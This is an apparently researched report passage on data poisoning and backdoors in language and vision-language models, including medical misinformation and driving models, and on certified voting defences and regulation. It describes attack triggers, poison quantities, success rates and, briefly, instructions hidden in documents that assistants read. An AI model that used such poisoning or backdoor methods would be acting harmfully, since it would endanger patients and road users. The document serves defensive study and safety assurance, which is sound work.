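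Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per query, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors could bring the time back down, but it would still take 500 models' worth of computation. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the computation for the earlier layers. This made queries about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

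### Certifying training on preferences

The other experiments covered training on human preferences, in which a model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public preference dataset into 20 shards and used them to train an ensemble for each of three small models. With 20 shards, the radius cannot exceed ten. The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen1.5-4B.

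| Budget | First token stable, plain vote | First token stable, run-off | Harmful token blocked, TPA | Average tokens before a harmful one is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | 100% | 100% | 25.4 |
| 3 | 79.7% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 23.9 |
| 5 | 67.4% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 21.8 |
| 7 | 50.2% | 80.1% | 72.6% | 14.7 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% | 8.6 |

The run-off column uses Run-Off Election, described earlier, which helped much more here than it had with image classifiers. Even so, the guarantee of stability covered an average of only about eight tokens at a budget of 1 and about one at a budget of 9. The harmful token in the TPA column came from the dataset's more helpful but unsafe response to the same prompt. For Gemma2-2B, another of the models, the share of prompts with this token blocked fell from 100% at a budget of 1 to 26% at a budget of 9.

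Collective certificates, which assume the attacker has one budget for all 100 prompts, gave better results. At a budget of 9, they guaranteed that the harmful first token would stay blocked on at least 92% of prompts for each of the three models.

These budgets are small compared with known attacks. Souly and colleagues cite an attack by Wan and colleagues that needed only 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative. A budget of 9 would not cover that attack, but the tool-calling certificate would cover 100 insertions for the median query. In their own fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

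Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen subject after a trigger. In the worst case, voting reduced the attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. No certificate accounts for this result, because that much poison would reach every shard. One possible reason is that each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples. Each also trained for only a twentieth as many steps, so it may have learned less of everything.

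If each model writes a five-token phrase before each vote, the ensemble needs only a fifth as many rounds as when it votes on single tokens. Longer phrases split the vote, because models may word the same meaning differently. In tests with five-token phrases, the guarantees were similar to those for single tokens and became stronger later in the response. Ghitu and Wicker found that this was partly because the models gave the same stock refusals, especially when each had little training data. Some of the certified text may therefore be safe because it consists of unhelpful refusals.

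### Random outputs and whole poisoned sources

The voting proof requires an unchanged model to cast the same vote every time. Language models usually choose each token by a weighted random draw, and the preference experiments did too, with settings that kept the randomness low. The proof still works if the developer fixes the random numbers in advance or has each model always vote for its most likely token. If the developer draws new numbers for every query, an unchanged model's vote can change by chance, so the developer needs a probabilistic certificate instead.

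A budget counted in examples may also be a poor fit for fine-tuning data bought from outside suppliers. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, point out that a malicious supplier can corrupt everything it provides. They fine-tune a separate model on each supplier's data, generate new responses from what the models agree on, and train one fresh model on those responses. Only this final model has to run for each query, instead of the whole ensemble. The method assumes that more suppliers teach the wanted skill than teach any one unwanted behaviour. It suppressed several kinds of unwanted behaviour in tests, but it has no certificate.

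A model trained on generated responses could in principle inherit a certificate. If the prompts came from a trusted source and every response were provably stable at a given budget, no attack within that budget could alter the new model's training data. But a single unstable response among thousands would break the guarantee, and in Narang and colleagues' method the prompts come from the suppliers.

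### Adapting a model with a few examples

Certificates are easier to obtain when the model only has to classify and the developer uses few examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeFCert for models such as CLIP, which represent images and text as points in the same space. The developer provides a few labelled images per class, and LeFCert assigns a new image to the class whose examples and written label are closest to it. Another version works on graphs.

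LeFCert limits the effect of poison by discarding the largest and smallest distances in each class and averaging the rest. If a class has ten examples and the method discards three distances at each end, it averages the fourth to seventh smallest. An attacker who alters three examples can raise this average at most to that of the original seventh to tenth distances, and lower it at most to that of the first to fourth. The prediction is safe if the winning class remains closest under the least favourable limits the attacker's budget allows, after adjusting for the written labels.

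LeFCert's certified accuracy on Tiered-ImageNet, a collection of photographs, was 92% when an attacker could replace any three of the labelled examples, compared with 70% for FCert, an earlier method that ignores the written labels. LeFCert takes less than a second to check five test images and does not need hundreds of models. But its proof covers only the labelled examples that the developer adds, not the captioned web images from which CLIP-style models learn. Carlini and colleagues poisoned this kind of data in their own copy of LAION-400M.

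### The gap in pretraining

TPA also takes the pretrained model as given and certifies only against changes to the fine-tuning data. In the tool-calling experiment, all 500 models started as copies of the same pretrained model. If that model had contained a backdoor that survived fine-tuning, the copies could all have voted for the attacker's choice, and the certificate would still have been true. Hu and colleagues' experiments show that backdoors can survive this kind of adaptation.

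None of the methods described so far has certified the pretraining of a language model. Developers could in principle apply the voting proof to pretraining, but covering 250 inserted documents would take at least 500 separately pretrained models, even if their votes were unanimous. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them would leave 520 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model Souly and colleagues trained. The proof would also have to cover the removal of duplicate documents, which raises the same problem as the filters described earlier.

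Developers might need far fewer models if they could prove that one document cannot control a model's vote. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, which suggests that large models have some resistance of this kind. But that was one attack with one type of trigger, and a certificate would require a proof that covers every possible set of 100 documents.

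## Evidence of poisoning risk in medicine and driving

Language models get much of their medical information from training on web text. None of the certificates described so far covers this stage of training. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested what an attacker could do at this stage in an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, even a small amount of medical misinformation in the training data can produce a model that puts patients at risk.

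### False medical text in pretraining data

The researchers used the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, according to the technology news site TechSpot. About 4.5% of the Pile's documents dealt with these topics. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write convincing but false articles, then used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered collections made more false claims about the targeted topics and produced more harmful content on other medical subjects.

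The researchers then reduced the amount of poisoned data. In the smallest test, misinformation about vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper as saying that this took 2,000 articles, which cost 5 dollars to generate. Harmful content, meaning false or dangerous statements in the model's answers, rose by 4.8% compared with a model trained on the unaltered text. TechSpot adds that more than 7% of the poisoned model's answers contained incorrect information. The experiment did not involve patients.

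The evidence for an effect at the smallest dose is weaker than the headlines suggested. Carew, in a summary for clinicians, gives a p-value of 0.038, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If the poison had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about four times in 100. Carew also points out that the researchers used a single training dataset.

For anyone buying a medical model, the more important finding is that the poisoned models did about as well as the unpoisoned ones on all five medical benchmarks. Such benchmarks are mostly exam questions with fixed answers, and a model can answer those correctly but still make false claims when it writes freely. Changing the prompts or training the models further to follow instructions did not undo the damage.

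The researchers also built a program that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of them work, reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the program an F1 score of 85.7%, a measure that combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of warnings that are correct. Together, these figures imply that about 80% of the warnings were correct. That share would be lower for an unpoisoned model, which makes fewer harmful statements to catch. The program is a heuristic defence, and an attacker who knew which relationships the graph lacked could target those.

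It is uncertain how the attack would scale to larger models. The researchers estimated that poisoning LLaMA 2, a Meta model trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than 100 dollars, assuming the share of poison stays at 0.001%. In the 250-document study described in the previous section, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, which would make a larger model much cheaper to attack than this estimate suggests. But that backdoor used a trigger that never appeared in the clean text, whereas the Pile contains much accurate writing about vaccines that competes with the false articles. The share may therefore matter more for misinformation than for backdoors.

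### The claim that a few hundred samples suffice

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care AI system, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, however large the training set is. They based this conclusion on a synthesis of 41 studies and ran no attacks of their own. The table shows the main evidence they give for language and image models.

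| Model and intended medical use | Poisoned samples | Success rate | Study cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model for clinical notes and diagnosis | 250–500 | 60–80% | Poisoning of instruction tuning, 2023 |
| Language model for clinical decisions | 100–250 | 60–75% | Poisoning of human feedback, 2023 |
| Convolutional network for radiology and pathology | 100–500 | 70–95% | BadNets, 2019 version |
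| Vision transformer for medical images | 200–400 | 65–85% | *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, 2018 |

The first column mostly lists medical settings where such a model might be used, rather than ones the cited researchers tested. According to the paper, the first language study used standard text datasets, and the work on convolutional networks used general photographs along with "some medical imaging datasets". BadNets is about handwritten digits and traffic signs. The last row cites a 2018 paper for vision transformers, which researchers did not introduce until 2020, so that paper cannot have tested them. The ten further works that the table points to in a supplement may contain better evidence for images, but the studies it names for the two image rows do not establish the claim.

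The evidence is stronger for language models, since Abtahi and colleagues can cite the 250-document study. But that study tested simple backdoors, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned data. Abtahi and colleagues also caution that the studies covered models of up to 13 billion parameters, while hospitals increasingly use models with more than 100 billion.

Their explanation of why dataset size should not matter is also incomplete. They argue that training usually passes over the data several times, so 250 poisoned samples give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures to the attacker's pattern. But clean samples are repeated just as often, so the proportions stay the same. Elsewhere they describe small specialised datasets as more vulnerable, noting that 250 samples are 2.5% of 10,000 images, which is inconsistent with the claim that only the number of poisoned samples matters.

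A few hundred samples is still a reasonable figure to plan for, because one insider could add that many during ordinary work, and the experiments on language models show that it is sometimes enough. But the paper does not give a measured threshold for radiology or pathology. It constructs eight hypothetical attacks, on systems ranging from pneumonia detection to organ allocation, and gives each a confidence grade. Five are graded medium and three low. None receives the top grade, which is for scenarios that health-care studies directly support.

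### Backdoors in driving models

Early experiments on driving attacked single components. BadNets included an attack on traffic-sign recognition, and in 2022 Han and colleagues planted a backdoor in software that detects lane markings. A traffic cone in the image could make the software misread the lane, according to Sosnin and colleagues. Recent studies have turned to vision-language models, which take camera images and a written question, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross, and answer in words. Some research systems use these answers to plan what the car does next.

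*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small and a large version of DriveVLM, a vision-language model for driving, on questions about recorded street scenes from the DriveLM-nuScenes dataset. The backdoor required both a certain kind of graffiti in the scene and a question in a language other than the usual English. When both were present, the model worked the attacker's content into an otherwise plausible answer. With only one present, it was meant to behave normally.

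In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a backdoor to slow the model's answers. When a faint reflection appeared in the front camera's image, the model began its answer with a long irrelevant passage, either a funny story or a notice about a software update. The useful part came afterwards and was often still correct. The researchers tested reflections of six kinds of object on two models, using questions from DriveLM.

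| Study | Model | Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate | Performance without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | DriveVLM-Base | 2.5%, 5% and 10% | 86.67% on average | Better on most measures |
| Wang and colleagues | DriveVLM-Large | 2.5%, 5% and 10% | 90.00% on average | Better on most measures |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | 10% | 0% to 45.8%, depending on reflection and passage | No noticeable loss, according to the researchers |
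| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA-Adapter, 7 billion parameters | 10% | 13.4% to 42.9%, depending on reflection and passage | No noticeable loss, according to the researchers |

The graffiti backdoor's false activation rate averaged 0.19% in the smaller model and was zero in the larger one, so ordinary test drives would be unlikely to reveal it. BLEU-1, one of the measures that improved, rose by 5.49 points. It counts how many words of an answer also appear in a reference answer, so it is a poor guide to safety. If the reference is "the pedestrian is crossing" and the model answers "the pedestrian is not crossing", four of the answer's five words match.

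The graffiti study may also assume a stronger attacker than someone who can only tamper with data. As written, the formula the model minimises during training gives the poisoned examples their own weight, which someone who only contributes examples to a dataset could not set.

The delays in the reflection study are harder to interpret. In one test on LLaMA-Adapter, the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. If a model wrote 50 words a second, the extra text would take about one second, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres. That delay would matter if the car waited for the whole answer before braking, but not if a separate system handled emergency braking.

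Both teams used only recorded images, with the graffiti or reflections added by software, and never ran a model in a vehicle. The success rates therefore count bad answers and are weak evidence of how often a car would make a dangerous manoeuvre. A moving car's camera would capture graffiti from changing distances and angles, which could weaken the trigger, but it would also have many chances to capture it.

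### What medicine and driving have in common

Both fields pool data from sources that no single organisation controls, such as groups of hospitals or fleets of cars. The European Health Data Space, a planned health data network across the EU's 27 member states, will cover about 450 million people. Abtahi and colleagues warn that its national authorities differ in how well they protect their systems, so an attacker could look for the weakest.

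Rare cases remain vulnerable even in a large pooled dataset. Suppose a dataset contains a million scans, of which 500 show a particular cancer. An attacker who mislabels 250 of those has altered 0.025% of the dataset but half of the examples of that cancer. Driving datasets have similar weak points, such as an uncommon road sign or a low sun shining into the camera.

The same arithmetic makes overall accuracy a poor way to detect poisoning. If five of 10,000 test scans show the rare cancer and the model misses all five, its accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Overall accuracy hid a similar loss in the repaired traffic-sign classifier described earlier. Developers can report results for each class separately, but that would not usually reveal a backdoor.

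In medicine, a poisoned model may also be mistaken for an ordinarily biased one. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a lung-cancer detector that misses tumours mainly in certain groups of patients, which doctors might attribute to known inequalities in care. That would be a reasonable suspicion, since a review cited by Artsi and colleagues found measurable demographic bias in 22 of 24 studies of medical language models. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from expert judgement rather than measurement, that such an attack would take six to 12 months to discover, and sometimes years.

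### Human review, speed and control over data

A doctor usually decides whether to act on a medical model's advice. How much this protects patients depends on whether doctors can tell good advice from bad, and the evidence is mixed. In a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which a language model had raised a red alert about a clinician's entry. They rated 91.8% of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

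These clinicians did not automatically accept the computer's advice, which would limit the harm from a poisoned model. But they also disregarded much sound advice, so their scepticism did not reliably separate good advice from bad. The trial did not involve poisoned models, and clinicians might find deliberately plausible misinformation harder to reject than ordinary errors.

Abtahi and colleagues propose a system called MEDLEY, which runs several models from different suppliers and shows doctors the cases on which the models disagree. It resembles the voting methods described earlier, but it has no certificate, because models from different suppliers may have learned from the same poisoned data. It would also have to distinguish an attack from normal disagreement, which the researchers put at 3% to 5% of cases even among expert radiologists. They describe their configurations as theoretical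 and unvalidated.

Only some of this carries over to driving, where decisions must be made faster. Artsi and colleagues note that newer reasoning models can take five to 10 seconds to respond. A doctor reading a scan can wait that long and ask a colleague afterwards, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 140 to 280 metres in that time, and a passenger who is not watching the road cannot correct a steering error. In medicine, a misread scan may affect only one patient, but the error can go unnoticed for months while the model repeats it for others.

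Carmakers generally have more control over data collection than hospitals do. A carmaker can choose the sensors, decide which recordings to keep and send a car back to film a junction again, whereas a hospital cannot recreate a patient's past illness to check a record. Many people also need access to hospital data to do their jobs, including radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators. Privacy rules complicate checks across patients and institutions, although Abtahi and colleagues regard this as a practical obstacle that hospitals can overcome. Carmakers have less of an advantage when they build on another organisation's vision-language model, because they did not collect its training data.

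### The record of real incidents

None of these medical or driving studies documents a deliberate poisoning of a deployed system. Abtahi and colleagues call their scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents", and the two driving papers report laboratory work. The case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows that people will poison a deployed system when they can, but Tay could not injure anyone.

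The lack of a documented case is weak evidence of safety, because poisoning that looks like bias or an ordinary mistake may never be investigated, and a company that found it might not disclose it. The lack of a case is equally weak evidence of hidden attacks. Even for unintentional errors, the link between bad output and injury is poorly documented. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a literature review, found no direct evidence about patient outcomes, such as delayed treatment, hospital admission or death, after incorrect AI advice.

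Attackers may also have easier methods than data poisoning. Many medical assistants search documents while answering, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or clinical note that the assistant reads. For such tools, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) judges that the risk at the point of use is often more pressing than data poisoning. A certificate for the training data does not protect against attacks at that point.

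### Certified budgets beside attack sizes

Researchers have tested a few certified defences on medical and driving data. The table lists their budgets, which earlier sections describe, alongside the attacks above. The attacks and certificates come from different models and datasets, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

| Data | What the certificate covers | Attack for comparison |
|---|---|---|
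| Retinal scans (Abstract Gradient Training) | About 600 wrong labels or 500 altered scans per batch before the benefit of retraining is no longer provable | 100 to 500 samples in total |
| Traffic signs (Deep Partition Aggregation) | 20 insertions or deletions, or ten altered images, for at least half of the test images | 980 altered images, if the attacker poisons 2.5% |
| Steering angles (Abstract Gradient Training) | Tested with up to 300 angles per batch, each altered by at most 0.01 | No comparable attack |
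| Medical text for pretraining | Nothing | 2,000 articles |

The retinal-scan certificate is the only one that reaches the size of a reported attack, even if every poisoned scan falls in the same batch. But it assumes that the attacker changes each pixel only slightly, so it would not cover a conspicuous patch. It also gives little protection against backdoors and covers only the scans used for retraining.

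For traffic signs, poisoning 2.5% of the 39,209 images would mean altering about 980, roughly 100 times as many as the certificate allows. The larger certificate for label flips does not apply, because both driving backdoors alter images as well as labels. The steering certificate covers many tiny errors in the recorded angles, but an attacker who wanted to cause a sharp turn would need larger errors.

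A voting defence would need at least 4,000 language models to guarantee robustness against the 2,000 false articles, by the same calculation used earlier for 250 documents. Each model would train on only 25 million tokens, far too few to produce a useful medical assistant.

The comparison looks better when the attacker controls one contributor and the budget counts contributors. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' examples, 50 institutions supply 20,000 samples each, and one of them inserts 250 poisoned samples. If each institution's data formed one shard, the poison could change only one of 50 votes, so a lead of three votes would certify the answer. Each model would have far more data than the 1,000 images per shard in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but it would see only one institution's cases of a rare disease, losing much of the benefit of pooling data.

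## Whether safety-critical use requires a formal guarantee

A voting ensemble can protect a pooled medical dataset against a corrupt hospital, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Regulators could require developers of medical and driving software to accept that loss. The argument for such a rule starts from the limits of ordinary testing.

### What three million tests can show

Suppose a model fails on each input with probability p, and failures are independent. The probability that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million and n is three million, this comes to just under 5%. A developer whose model passes three million tests can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in a million. The number of failure-free tests needed for any small p is roughly

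n ≈ 3/p

A single failure raises the requirement from three million tests to about 4.7 million. For very rare outcomes, the number of tests required becomes impractical. Road travel in the United States causes roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a developer would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that self-driving cars are no deadlier.

The formula also requires the tests to be independent and to resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records three million frames in under 28 hours, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer than three million independent tests.

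An attacker can make the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was tested on. A backdoored model might read scans correctly unless a certain mark appears in the corner. If one ordinary scan in a billion contains the mark by chance, three million tests have a 0.3% chance of including it. The model will almost certainly pass, and the claimed failure rate will be true of ordinary scans, but it puts no limit on failures among scans the attacker marks. The attacker can also defeat a larger test by choosing a rarer mark.

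A certificate for a single prediction avoids this problem because the developer computes it for the input that has arrived, including the mark. But the share of inputs that receive a certificate is itself measured on test data. If 80% of test scans receive one, an attacker may still be able to pick scans from the other 20%. The system must therefore check for a certificate each time it gives an answer and have a safe fallback when there is none.

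Abtahi and colleagues conclude that patient safety may require models with "verifiable robustness guarantees". They observe that regulators and clinical validation procedures rarely require even tests against deliberate attacks.

### Objections to requiring certificates

Controlling who supplies the data may reduce the risk more easily. US government guidance from 2025, as summarised by the trade publication ExecutiveGov, recommends checking the source of data during collection and running quality controls. A hospital can require staff to sign their uploads, limit how many scans each account may add, and keep a log. These measures do not lower the model's accuracy, and they also catch honest mistakes. A carmaker that trains only on recordings from its own test vehicles may get most of the protection it needs this way.

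Signature checks show who supplied a record, but a malicious technician's uploads would also carry valid signatures. Access controls still help a developer justify a certificate's poisoning budget, the maximum number of poisoned records it covers, which would otherwise be a guess. If each technician can upload 20 scans a day and the hospital audits the uploads every 30 days, a lone technician can insert at most 600 scans between audits.

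A stronger objection is that a less accurate model harms people even if nobody attacks it. Suppose a screening programme sees 1,000 cancers a year and the certified model finds 30 fewer than an ordinary one. Suppose also that a successful attack on the ordinary model would hide 600 cancers before anyone noticed. Let q be the probability, in any year, of an attack that the certificate would have stopped. The certified model prevents more missed cancers than it causes only if

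q × 600 > 30

so q must exceed 5% a year. At 0.1%, the programme would miss 30 extra cancers a year to avoid an average of 0.6. Nobody has a reliable estimate of q, and the lack of documented attacks on medical models makes it hard to argue for a figure as high as 5%.

The developer can reduce this loss by keeping the ordinary model and running the certified one beside it. The software accepts an answer only if the two models agree and the answer has a certificate, and it sends every other scan to a radiologist. An attacker within the budget may still corrupt the ordinary model, but the software will not accept its answer unless the certified model would have given the same one after training on clean data. The main drawback is then extra work for radiologists rather than missed cancers.

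A self-driving car cannot wait for a specialist when its classifier has no certified answer. Its fallback may be to slow down or stop, which is dangerous on a motorway, and it might have to do so often. Levine and Feizi's traffic-sign classifier would have lacked a certified answer for roughly half the signs if protection against more than 20 changes to the training data had been required. For driving, the loss of accuracy and the lack of a good fallback are strong reasons not to make today's certificates compulsory.

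A stable prediction also does not guarantee that a vehicle or a treatment is safe. A car's reading of a stop sign can be correct and certified, yet the car can still hit someone because its planning software miscalculates the braking distance. An uncertified reading may be harmless if the car's map also shows the junction. A regulator should therefore not accept a certificate as sufficient evidence of safety, though it may be necessary for one part of the safety case.

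### Certificates as part of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. Britain has required one for every offshore oil and gas installation since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988 killed 167 people. The developer starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Reviewers can then look for weak evidence and for dangers the claims don't cover.

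The part of a safety case that deals with data poisoning might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An attacker could have corrupted only a stated amount of the training data | Upload limits, access records and audits |
| That amount could not have changed the model's answer | Certificate |
| The answer is usually right when the data are clean | Tests on cases with trusted labels |
| The deployed model is the one the developer trained | Signed code and parameters |
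| A wrong or missing answer seldom leads to injury | Trials of the whole system, including its users or other sensors |

A developer without a certificate could support the second claim with a heuristic defence that adaptive attackers have failed to break. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do before something else catches it. If two radiologists read every scan without seeing the model's answer, poisoning can do little damage and test results may be enough. If the software alone decides which scans go unread, the argument depends heavily on the second claim, and a proof is much more valuable.

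Reviewers should also check whether one event could undermine several claims. For example, an administrator who can both add training data and edit the access records could exceed the budget and hide the evidence.

### What European law requires

Article 15(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their behaviour. Developers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including data poisoning. The article also covers tampering with pretrained components, which most certificates leave out. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article doesn't require a proof or set a poisoning budget.

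A separate rule on data management, Article 10, requires developers to verify where their data came from and how they were collected, according to *Envenenar la IA* in the Catalan newspaper Segre. This is a process control, and it would help a developer justify a poisoning budget.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that only high-risk systems must meet Article 15, while the most powerful general-purpose models come under different rules in Article 55. Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says AI-enabled medical devices stay within the high-risk rules after the 2026 Digital Omnibus reform.

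The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, delayed these rules until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage. A device already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but developers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

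Article 15 could also become narrower for medical devices. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and the Commission may limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to vehicle type approval, the process by which authorities clear a car model for sale. Several of those articles amend older product laws, and the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII* lists the EU's 2019 vehicle-safety regulation among the laws they amend. The amendments require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Until it does, a carmaker has no duty under Article 15 to defend its driving model against poisoning.

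Technical standards will probably influence developers more than the brief wording of Article 15. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft standard, *prEN 18282*, for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish the final version in January 2027. The draft has separate requirements for preventing, detecting and responding to data poisoning, and a clause on "poisoning resistance testing". If a technique is not reasonably attainable, developers may use another measure, provided they justify the choice in writing. The draft states that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a product following it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

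A certificate could therefore support a developer's case under Article 15, but a developer can comply without one.

### American and international rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some health-care AI as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). For devices that can connect to the internet, section 524B of the federal drug and device law requires manufacturers to maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. This is mainly a process requirement and does not mention certificates against poisoning.

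The FDA's most relevant text on AI is a draft from January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe their data, validation, risk management, cybersecurity and monitoring when they apply to sell an AI-enabled device. In a guide reviewed in October 2026, the security company Blue Goat Cyber says the draft is still for comment only and does not set current requirements. The company lists data poisoning among the threats an application should address.

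The draft may nonetheless have affected how the FDA reviews applications. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the agency has asked dramatically more questions about AI security since the draft and a related industry report appeared. Some concern data poisoning, and some concern devices with no internet connection. A law firm's impression of its clients' applications is limited evidence, but it suggests that manufacturers may have to explain their defences before any binding rule requires it.

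The FDA's final guidance from August 2025 covers plans for changing an AI-enabled device after approval, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will assess them. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". More guidance on AI may follow, since the agency has made it a priority for the 2027 financial year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). For devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) has so far published only a discussion paper, which seeks comments on evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards.

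The main binding text for vehicles is UN Regulation No. 155, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States does not use the UN approval system. Manufacturers must run a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and use, and must manage risks from their suppliers. They must also assess the risks to each type of vehicle and test whether their protections work. The regulation's list of threats concentrates on vehicle networks, software updates and the servers that communicate with cars. The list does not include data poisoning, so manufacturers would have to identify that risk in their own assessments.

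ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, deals directly with AI safety in road vehicles. It covers dataset management, testing and monitoring in use, and calls for an assurance argument, which is similar to a safety case. A developer could use a certificate as evidence in that argument, but the specification does not require one. The specification itself is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it binding.

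NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks, cited earlier for its definitions, is also voluntary. It gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary and discusses the limits of known defences, but does not set a required level of protection.

| Text | Legal force | Proof required? | Testing | Process controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding on AI in medical devices from August 2028, with exceptions | No | One possible measure | Required where appropriate |
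| CEN-CENELEC draft | None yet | No | Included | Included |
| FDA rules and guidance | Section 524B is binding; guidance on AI is not | No | Recommended | Required for connected devices |
| UN R155 | Binding in the EU and other places that apply it | No | Required | Required |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | No | Included | Included, with an assurance argument |
| NIST catalogue | Voluntary | No | Discussed | Discussed |

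### An assurance claim for a hospital classifier

The following example uses invented figures to show what a developer would have to state. Twenty-five hospitals each contribute 12,000 chest X-rays to train software that looks for a collapsed lung. Radiologists eventually read every scan, and the software moves suspected cases to the front of the queue. The developer trains one model on each hospital's scans, and the 25 models vote "collapsed" or "normal". The claim is:

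*If at most two hospitals supplied corrupted data, every certified answer is the one the software would have given if all the data had been clean.*

The claim covers all 300,000 training scans and their labels. Each scan belongs to the hospital whose machine took it, as shown by the machine's digital signature. Copies made when a patient transfers therefore do not carry one hospital's poison into another's model. Each hospital's own radiologists label its scans. If one company's program labelled the scans for all 25 hospitals, an attacker who compromised that program could corrupt every model, and the claim would not apply. The models start from random parameters, so there are no earlier training data to consider. The claim does not cover tampering with the training code or the finished models, which needs separate evidence.

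The developer expects an attacker to be an insider at one hospital. Access records show that some staff work at two hospitals but none at three, which justifies a budget of two corrupted hospitals. An answer needs at least 15 of the 25 votes to receive a certificate, because a 15 to 10 majority would still be 13 to 12 if two hospitals' votes switched. The certificate holds even if an attacker corrupts all 24,000 scans from two hospitals, but one corrupted scan from each of three hospitals would exceed the budget.

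The developer measures the ensemble's certified share and accuracy on 10,000 scans with trusted labels, and compares the ensemble with a single model trained on all the hospitals' combined data.

| Result | All 10,000 scans | 500 scans with a collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model correct | 9,400 | 450 |
| Ensemble correct | 9,100 | 425 |
| Ensemble certified and correct | 7,900 | 285 |
| Ensemble certified but wrong | 300 | 15 |
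| Ensemble not certified | 1,800 | 200 |

The ensemble certifies 82% of all answers but only 60% of those for patients with a collapsed lung. Its overall clean accuracy is three percentage points lower than the pooled model's, and its clean accuracy for collapsed lungs is five points lower. The developer therefore has to report the figures for collapsed lungs as well as the overall figures.

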